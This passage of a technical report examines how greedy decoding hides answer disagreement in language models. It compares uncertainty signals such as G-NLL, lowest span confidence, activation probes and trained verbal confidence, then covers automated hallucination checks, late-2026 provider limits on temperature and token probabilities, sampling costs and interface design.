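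The sarcasm and sentiment results also suggest when extra samples are worth drawing. Voting helped most when the entropy of the labels was between 0.3 and 0.7 of its maximum, and hardly at all below 0.2 or above 0.8. Joshi and colleagues recommend greedy decoding outside the middle range. But they measured entropy with 16 samples, so anyone who follows this rule has already drawn the samples, unless a signal that takes less compute can predict the entropy.

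### A fixed answer with random checks beside it

An operator can show every user the greedy answer and still draw samples in the background. Much of the evidence that disagreement predicts error comes from this setup, since Manakul et al. and Farquhar et al. both checked a fixed or nearly fixed answer against separate samples.

In the museum example, the user would see A every time, while the operator would find that only about four in ten samples agree with it. The operator could then withhold the answer, add a warning or look up the date. Checking agreement requires several extra answers per question and permission to sample from the model. An outsider whose interface offers only greedy decoding can't run this check, but may still learn something from the greedy answer itself.

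### The probability of the greedy answer

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, even when it decodes greedily. If the museum's year is a single token, the model gives A a probability of 0.4. Reading this probability directly is more informative than drawing ten samples, which can only estimate it.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to use this probability. It starts from scoring rules, which penalize a probability forecast according to what actually happens. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the true probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If the outcomes come from the model's own distribution, the average penalty is the entropy, which is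 the basis of semantic entropy.

The zero-one rule instead imposes no penalty if the outcome is the one the forecast ranked highest, and a penalty of 1 otherwise. If $y^*$ is the most probable text, the average penalty is

$$1 - p(y^* \mid x)$$

For the museum question, the logarithmic rule gives 1.28 and the zero-one rule gives 0.6. The full derivation also includes a term for uncertainty about the model's weights, but the researchers leave it out because it is too hard to estimate. As a result, neither measure can catch a false answer that the model gives a high probability.

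They replace $1 - p(y^* \mid x)$ with $-\ln p(y^* \mid x)$, which ranks questions in the same order. Finding the most probable text would take a search through an enormous number of possibilities, so they use the greedy text instead and call the result G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The score is 0.92 for the museum question and 0.05 for the well-known question. The greedy sentence for the bridge question has a probability of 0.20 and scores 1.61, while the most probable sentence would score 1.20.

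To see how much this shortcut matters, Aichberger and colleagues simulated 2,000 distributions over four-token texts with a 20-token vocabulary, which is small enough to compute the true values. Greedy decoding usually found a text whose probability was close to the highest. Entropy estimates from a few samples varied much more.

They then tested G-NLL on quiz questions, Google searches and elementary math problems. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon Mamba (7 billion). The models answered in short phrases or full sentences. The researchers graded the greedy answer and also drew ten samples for the rival measures.

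G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the five sampling measures. The average covers 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method. The other rows below show averages over subsets of the published results.

| Answers | G-NLL, one greedy answer | Discrete semantic entropy, ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, base models | 0.78 | 0.76 |
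| Short phrases, instruction-tuned models | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Full sentences, base models | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Full sentences, instruction-tuned models | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| All combinations | 0.721 | 0.707 |

G-NLL beat every sampling measure in 13 of the 18 combinations. It lost in three of the six with full sentences and in both short-phrase combinations for the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama. That model had the largest gap on full sentences, with 0.562 for G-NLL and 0.600 for discrete semantic entropy. Since people mostly use instruction-tuned models and often want full sentences, the overall average somewhat overstates how well G-NLL works in typical use.

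Variation in wording probably explains some of these losses. If a model is certain of a fact but has ten equally likely ways to phrase it, G-NLL is 2.30 and semantic entropy is zero. Aichberger and colleagues describe a version of their measure that uses the probability of the most likely meaning, but estimating that probability takes several samples.

Answer length may have helped G-NLL on short phrases, because G-NLL tends to rise with length and word-overlap grading favors scores that do. Its average lead over discrete semantic entropy on these answers was 0.019 with word-overlap grading and 0.011 with a language model as the grader.

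Greedy decoding removes disagreement between samples, but one greedy answer with its token probabilities did about as well as ten samples. In a further test on quiz questions, the likelihood of a greedy answer was a clearly better guide than the likelihood of a randomly sampled one, so greedy decoding improves this signal. Token probabilities are probably little help with errors that the model repeats in every sample, where Tan and colleagues found average token probability only slightly better than guessing.

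### The least certain pair of words

A single doubtful date can disappear in a score for a whole paragraph. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, look for the weakest point instead. They average the token probabilities within each word to get its confidence, $q_k$, and then find the pair of neighboring words with the lowest average:

$$R_{\text{LSC}} = -\ln \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

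Suppose a 40-word answer contains one year with a confidence of 0.40, while every other word has 0.95. If each word is one token, the average negative log-probability is 0.073, up from 0.051 if the year also had 0.95. Lowest Span Confidence rises more, from 0.05 to 0.39. Scoring words in pairs also makes the score less sensitive to one rare but correct word.

Qiao and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They graded greedy answers and drew six samples at temperature 1 for the methods that needed them. When they graded answers by similarity of meaning to a reference, Lowest Span Confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.80 across the 16 combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy averaged about 0.74 and scored higher in only two.

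The method did much worse on text that people had checked for factual errors. It scored 0.587 on 899 responses from RAGTruth, which covers question answering, summaries and descriptions of data. On FELM, a set of 847 open-ended responses, it averaged 0.596. The FELM test used the probabilities that three models assigned to existing responses rather than to responses they had generated themselves, which may have weakened the signal.

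Length is another possible reason for the gap. A longer answer has more pairs of words and so more chances of a low minimum, which raises the score for Lowest Span Confidence if the grader marks long correct answers wrong. The results for perplexity, which depends on average token probability, fit this explanation. For Llama 2 on two of the question sets, perplexity scored 0.39 and 0.32, so the answers marked wrong tended to have higher average token probabilities than those marked right, as would be expected if many of the answers marked wrong were long, fluent and correct. The 0.80 may therefore overstate how well Lowest Span Confidence finds false claims.

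### Reading the model's activations

An operator can also estimate uncertainty from the model's activations during greedy decoding. Jannik Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes for this in 2024. To build one, the operator samples several answers to each of many training questions and computes the semantic entropy for each question. A linear classifier then learns to predict from the model's activations whether the entropy is high or low. The trained probe needs only one pass through the model and no further samples. It can even make a prediction before the model starts to answer.

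This is plausible because Nakkiran and colleagues found that small add-ons could often predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Training the probes requires no answer key because they learn to predict disagreement rather than correctness. Kossen and colleagues reported that their probes transferred to new kinds of questions better than probes trained to predict correctness. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

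Probes trained on correctness can in principle catch some of those errors, but they need graded answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained such probes on greedy answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The greedy pass contained much more information about correctness than the text it produced. On 1,000 new quiz questions, the best probe, which read the middle layer at the last token of the answer, had an AUROC of 0.837. A probe on the first layer at the same token scored 0.619, the entropy of the model's first-token probabilities scored 0.701, and the confidence the model stated in words scored 0.554.

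### Rewording the question

Someone who receives only greedy text can still rephrase the question. A paraphrase changes the model's scores for the possible answers, and a small change can reverse a close ranking. In the museum example, A leads B by only 0.29. For the well-known question, the lead is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$, about ten times as large. Paraphrases that typically shift the gap by 1 would often change the greedy answer to the museum question but seldom change the answer to the well-known one.

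The GLUE experiment offers some evidence that greedy answers change in this way. If a model gets 90% of the original items right and has a robustness ratio of 0.8, it averages 72% on the rewritten versions. Rewriting must have changed at least 18% of its greedy answers on average, even though the right answers stayed the same. GPT-4o's ratios were near 0.8. The experiment does not show that the answers that changed were more likely to be wrong in the first place, as a detector requires.

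Qiao and colleagues tested their method against several others, including SRE, which compares answers to reworded questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, SRE's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the four question sets, and semantic entropy did better on all four. SRE also failed to produce valid rewordings for some questions. These results are discouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of rewording on greedy answers. Isolating it would require comparing, for example, greedy answers to ten paraphrases with ten sampled answers to the original question.

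Disagreement between answers to paraphrased prompts is also harder to interpret, because a rewording may slightly change what the question asks or make it easier to misread. Ten samples for one prompt show how the model spreads its probability across answers to that prompt, whereas differences among answers to ten paraphrases also reflect sensitivity to wording. The method needs no special access to the model, but the model must generate another full answer for each paraphrase.

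### Teaching a model to report its own reliability

If a model could state how consistent its answers would be, a single greedy reply would be enough. Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to do this. The model answered 2,000 quiz questions ten times each at temperature 0.7, and the number of correct answers to each question set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten.

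The paper reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal, but this appears to depend on the answer key, because the paper describes the signal as the number of correct samples. If all ten samples are correct, the greedy answer is almost certainly correct too, and if all ten are wrong, it is almost certainly wrong. Without the key, a detector can't distinguish ten identical right answers from ten identical wrong ones. The 0.999 therefore doesn't measure how well disagreement detects error, and the model learned to state its success rate rather than its consistency.

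Cacioli's preregistered experiment kept only the training questions on which the most common answer was correct, which left 1,107. Nearly all had high-confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, a change not in the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new quiz questions. Training on randomly shuffled targets gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement did not come merely from learning to write a percentage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test not used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616.

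The retrained model almost always output a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when the confidence was 5% and 77% of the time when it was 95%, so the numbers worked as a yes-or-no flag rather than as probabilities. Accuracy on the quiz questions also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. This was one unplanned run on one small model, so it shows that such training can work but not that it will work reliably.

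Reinforcement learning may avoid the loss of accuracy. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before answering whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. They sampled five attempts at each training question and used the answer key to label whether the model could solve it. For open-ended math, one correct attempt was enough. The model earned a reward whenever its decision matched the label.

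The researchers scored the decisions with macro F1, which averages how well a method identifies solvable and unsolvable questions and has a maximum of 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on math.

| Method | Answers needed first | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained self-assessment | 0 | 0.80 |
| Lowest token probability | 1 | 0.76 |
| Self-consistency | 5 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.75 |

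The trained model solved about as many math problems as it had before training and wrote about 151 tokens to reach each decision. Its macro F1 on science questions was only 0.64. The lowest token probability in one answer did about as well as the two methods that used five answers, which fits the results for G-NLL. But the target was whether the model could solve a problem in five attempts, not whether a particular answer was true.

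### What access each method needs

| Method | Needed for each question | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Samples beside the greedy answer | Permission to sample, and several extra answers | Nothing |
| G-NLL | The probability of each token in the greedy answer | Nothing |
| Lowest Span Confidence | The same probabilities and the text of each token | Nothing |
| Semantic entropy probe | Internal activations | Sampled answers to training questions |
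| Paraphrased questions | Text only, and an extra answer for each paraphrase | Nothing |
| Trained confidence or self-assessment | Text only, from the retrained model | Sampled attempts, an answer key and control of the weights |

The operator, who has access to everything in the table, can therefore still get the information from other signals. An outsider who receives token probabilities can too, at least when answers are short. Someone who receives only greedy text has to rely on paraphrases, which have little evidence behind them, or on the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence was nearly useless in Gemma 3 4B before training, but Del and colleagues found that in larger reasoning models, on subjects other than mathematics, it ranked answers almost as well as eight votes did. So how much greedy decoding hides from someone who sees only the text depends mostly on which model the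 service runs.

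## What users and automated checks can observe

Disagreement between sampled answers exposes an error only if a person or a program compares them. Chat applications usually show one answer at a time, so users have to ask again to get a second. Users who never ask again don't see any disagreement, so they lose no warning of errors when a service switches to greedy decoding.

Public data on how often people repeat a question to check an answer are hard to find. Chatbot companies could count repeated questions, but they do not appear to have published the figures. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the people who ask when the museum opened start a new chat and ask once more. Their two answers differ 70% of the time, so 3.5% of everyone who asks sees two different years, and the other 96.5% see only one.

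Asking again in the same chat is a weaker test than asking in a new one. The new answer is not an independent sample, because the model's input includes its earlier answer. The model may stay consistent with that answer, or change a correct answer because the repeated question resembles a complaint.

### How people react to conflicting answers

In *One vs. Many*, Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to seeing several answers without having to ask for them. Their 252 participants read one, two or three passages that a language model had written in answer to the same question, and some of the passages contradicted each other. Inconsistent passages made participants rate the AI as less capable, but also helped them understand the information. Understanding improved most among participants who read two passages rather than three.

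Readers can understand a subject better and still not be able to identify an error. For example, a reader who sees two different years for a museum's opening knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. People may also doubt the AI's correct answers because they think less of it.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) studied reliance more directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched people think aloud while using a model to answer factual questions, then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or the response gave sources.

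Those inconsistencies were within a single response, so greedy decoding would not have hidden them. The two experiments suggest that people respond sensibly to contradictions placed in front of them, but don't show that people look for contradictions on their own.

A service could therefore draw two samples for every question and show both only when they conflict. Users would see two answers to 70% of questions like the museum one, but to only about 6% of questions where the model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.97.

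### How an automated check works

A program can repeat every question, which few people would have the patience to do. A typical check has five steps:

1. The system generates the answer that it may show to the user.
2. It sends the same prompt several more times, as separate requests with no shared history.
3. It makes the answers comparable, either by extracting a year or a label or by asking another model which answers mean the same.
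4. It calculates a score, such as the share of extra answers that agree with the original one.
5. It compares the score with thresholds that the operator has chosen using questions with known answers. Depending on the result, it shows the answer, withholds it or refers the question to a person.

Suppose an operator draws ten extra answers to each question. The system shows the original answer if at least eight agree with it, looks the fact up if five to seven agree, and refers the question to a person if fewer than five agree. If the original answer to the museum question is A, which has a probability of 0.4, the system shows it about 1% of the time, looks the fact up 35% of the time and refers the question 63% of the time. If the original answer has a probability of 0.97, the system shows it 99.7% of the time, even if it is a misconception.

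NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for controlling chatbots, includes a simpler check based on SelfCheckGPT. In its original form, the check requests two extra replies at temperature 1 and asks a language model whether they agree with the reply the chatbot is about to give. If they don't, the developer can block the reply or attach a warning. If one conflicting reply is enough to raise a flag, the check flags A 84% of the time and the answer with a probability of 0.97 about 6% of the time.

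In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), Penny-Dimri and colleagues tested semantic entropy on questions from membership exams of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. When clinical experts assessed the responses, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.97, although the grouping by meaning succeeded in only 30% of cases.

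Exam questions are closer to medical practice than quiz questions are, but this was not a trial in a clinic. Such a trial would measure how many errors reached patients with and without the check, and how much time staff spent on false alarms. No such trial appears to be public.

Some developers have instead used token probabilities, which require no extra answers. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer describes using them to judge confidence in answers based on retrieved documents, and having to stop when moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer used them as a confidence signal for classification labels. The interface stopped returning them once the developer turned on structured outputs, which force replies into a fixed format. A fixed format makes answers easier to compare, so this developer had to choose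 between easier comparison and token probabilities.

### What providers allow in late 2026

Outsiders can run these checks only if the provider's interface allows it. The three largest American providers have restricted the sampling settings for their leading models.

Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or a later Opus model sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. (Top-k limits the choice to the $k$ most probable tokens.) According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave out all three settings, and some values cause an error. On Amazon's cloud platform, the previous version requires temperature to be 1 or unset and top-p to be 0.99 or unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

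Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google accepts requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k but ignores the values. It plans to return errors for such requests in future model generations. The newer Gemini 4 Argon also ignores these settings, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*. The models still sample their output. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists default values of 1 for temperature, 0.95 for top-p and 64 for top-k.

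OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so their users can't set temperature or top-p, or get token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 models.

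| Model | Choosing a temperature | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not supported, and some values cause an error | None listed in the guide |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 | Any value but the default causes an error | None listed in the guide |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Ignored | None listed in the guide |
| Gemini 3.6 and 3.8 Flash | Ignored | No longer returned |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Not supported |
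| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off | Only with reasoning turned off |

Other descriptions of these rules conflict, partly because developers often reach a model through an intermediary. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the sampling settings for Claude Sonnet 5 have no effect, but requests containing them still succeed. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers and may remove the settings first. Some descriptions are also wrong. For example, a table in *Constructive Feedback About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a developer's protest on Google's forum, lists Claude Opus 4.8 as offering full control over temperature, which contradicts Anthropic's documentation.

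Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, began offering token probabilities only in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to make applications more reliable. A developer later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests to two preview models had suddenly begun to fail with an error saying the feature was not supported. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user named J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that the feature was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return token probabilities.

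### Fixed settings and repeated calls

Developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon can't choose greedy decoding, so they can't accidentally hide disagreement between answers by setting the temperature to zero. If the provider samples at its default settings, repeated calls can still reveal that disagreement.

Anthropic also notes that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. To make output more consistent, Google recommends explicit instructions, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* recommends adjusting the level of reasoning or requiring a fixed format. These methods may narrow the range of answers, but they don't make the decoder greedy.

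OpenAI's guide gives no default temperature for its reasoning models, so developers have to test whether the answers vary. They could ask for an arbitrary eight-digit number in ten separate requests. Ten identical numbers would suggest greedy decoding or a stored answer, and agreement on other questions would then be weak evidence against hallucination.

An API that ignores a setting can cause more trouble than one that rejects it, because the developer may not notice. A company that sends temperature 0 to Gemini 3.6 Flash may believe its answers are repeatable when the model is sampling them. An ignored temperature can also make a disagreement check unreliable. Suppose a developer tuned a check at temperature 0.5, and it flags a question if any of ten answers differs. If a question's leading answer has a probability of 0.97 at temperature 1 and three others share the rest equally, the check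 flags it 0.3% of the time at 0.5 but 26% of the time at 1.

Google's default top-p would remove those false alarms, because the leading answer alone has a probability above 0.95 and the decoder drops the others. It would not affect the museum question, because all four years are needed to reach 0.95. These figures assume that each answer is a single token. In a reasoning model, the sampling settings also apply to every token of the reasoning, which makes their effect on the final answer much harder to predict. A developer who moves to a new model therefore has to choose the threshold again.

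Disagreement between sampled answers may also be less informative when reasoning is always on, as it was at high reasoning effort in Del and colleagues' tests. Claude Fable 5.2 always has reasoning available and decides how much to use, and GPT-6 Astra's lowest effort setting is "low".

### The price of asking again

Some interfaces used to return several answers to one request. Google Cloud now returns an error if a request to Gemini 3.8 Flash includes the setting for multiple answers, so each sample needs its own call. G-NLL needs only one answer, but developers can't use it without token probabilities.

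Sampling extra answers is expensive when output accounts for most of the cost. Since December 1, Google has charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Argon, counting its reasoning as output. A short question with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer costs about four cents, and asking it ten more times adds about 40 cents.

Repeats are relatively cheaper when the prompt is long. Google can reuse its processing of a prompt of at least 4,096 tokens while still sampling a new answer each time, and it charges 95% less for the reused part. Suppose the same question refers to a 50,000-token document. The first answer costs about 24 cents. Ten repeats would add $2.40 at full price, but about 50 cents if every repeat reuses the document.

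A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, which works through any interface that returns text. In Del and colleagues' tests, two samples with a stated confidence in each worked better than eight samples without it. This combination is probably the best starting point for a developer without access to token probabilities, though they would still have to test it on their model.

Methods that use the model's reasoning, such as Pandey and colleagues' count of hedges, have become harder to use. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has left the reasoning text empty by default, and developers who want a summary have to request one.

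### Where greedy decoding is still available

Greedy decoding remains available mainly for models with downloadable weights. People who run such a model on their own computers can choose any decoding method and read every token probability. Many companies also host these models. EmpirioLabs' *Gemma 4 26B-A4B API*, for example, accepts temperatures from 0 to 2, and EmpirioLabs describes 0 as deterministic. The API also offers a seed for reproducible sampling and returns token probabilities where the service supports them.

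OpenAI's smaller models are a partial exception. When reasoning is off, their users can apparently set a temperature of zero and request token probabilities.

In these examples, the interfaces that let a developer choose greedy decoding also offer sampling and token probabilities, and those that don't provide token probabilities generally don't offer greedy decoding either. A developer therefore rarely has only one greedily decoded answer to work with, unless a provider decodes greedily without disclosing it.

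Customers who use a finished product, such as a company's customer-service chatbot, can't see the probabilities or the decoding settings, which the company chooses. If the company runs an open-weight model at temperature zero and does no checks of its own, customers who repeat a question will usually get the same answer, even when the model is very uncertain.

### One answer on the screen

An interface can hide disagreement even when the model samples every answer. Suppose 100 people ask when the museum opened, each in a separate chat. On average, 40 of them see A, 30 see B, 20 see C and 10 see D. The disagreement is visible in the service's records, but each person sees one confident answer. Two of them might discover it if they compare answers, or the museum's staff might hear visitors quoting different years.

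A stored answer also removes that possibility, because all 100 people see the same year. An automated check has to bypass the store. Otherwise, its extra requests will return copies of one sample, and the agreement score will be perfect.

Systems that do more work before answering may also display only the result. If a system chooses its answer by a vote among ten samples, users can't tell a winner with four votes from one with ten unless the interface shows the count. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a "pro mode" that puts more model work into a request to improve reliability and then returns a single final answer. The guide does not specify whether that work includes comparing several candidate answers. If it does, the final answer doesn't show whether the candidates disagreed.

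Showing every sample would overwhelm most readers, and the experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that even three passages may help less than two. An interface could instead show the main answer with one conflicting alternative, or mark a detail, such as a date, that differs between samples. Showing a percentage is riskier, because readers may mistake "40% of answers agreed" for a 40% chance that the answer is right.

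Storing answers can greatly reduce the computation such checks need. Before a service stores its answer to a common question, it can draw ten extra samples and record how many agree with it. If 1,000 people then ask that question, the service has generated 11 answers instead of 1,000. It can attach a warning to every copy of a doubtful answer, or have someone look up the year before any visitor sees the answer.
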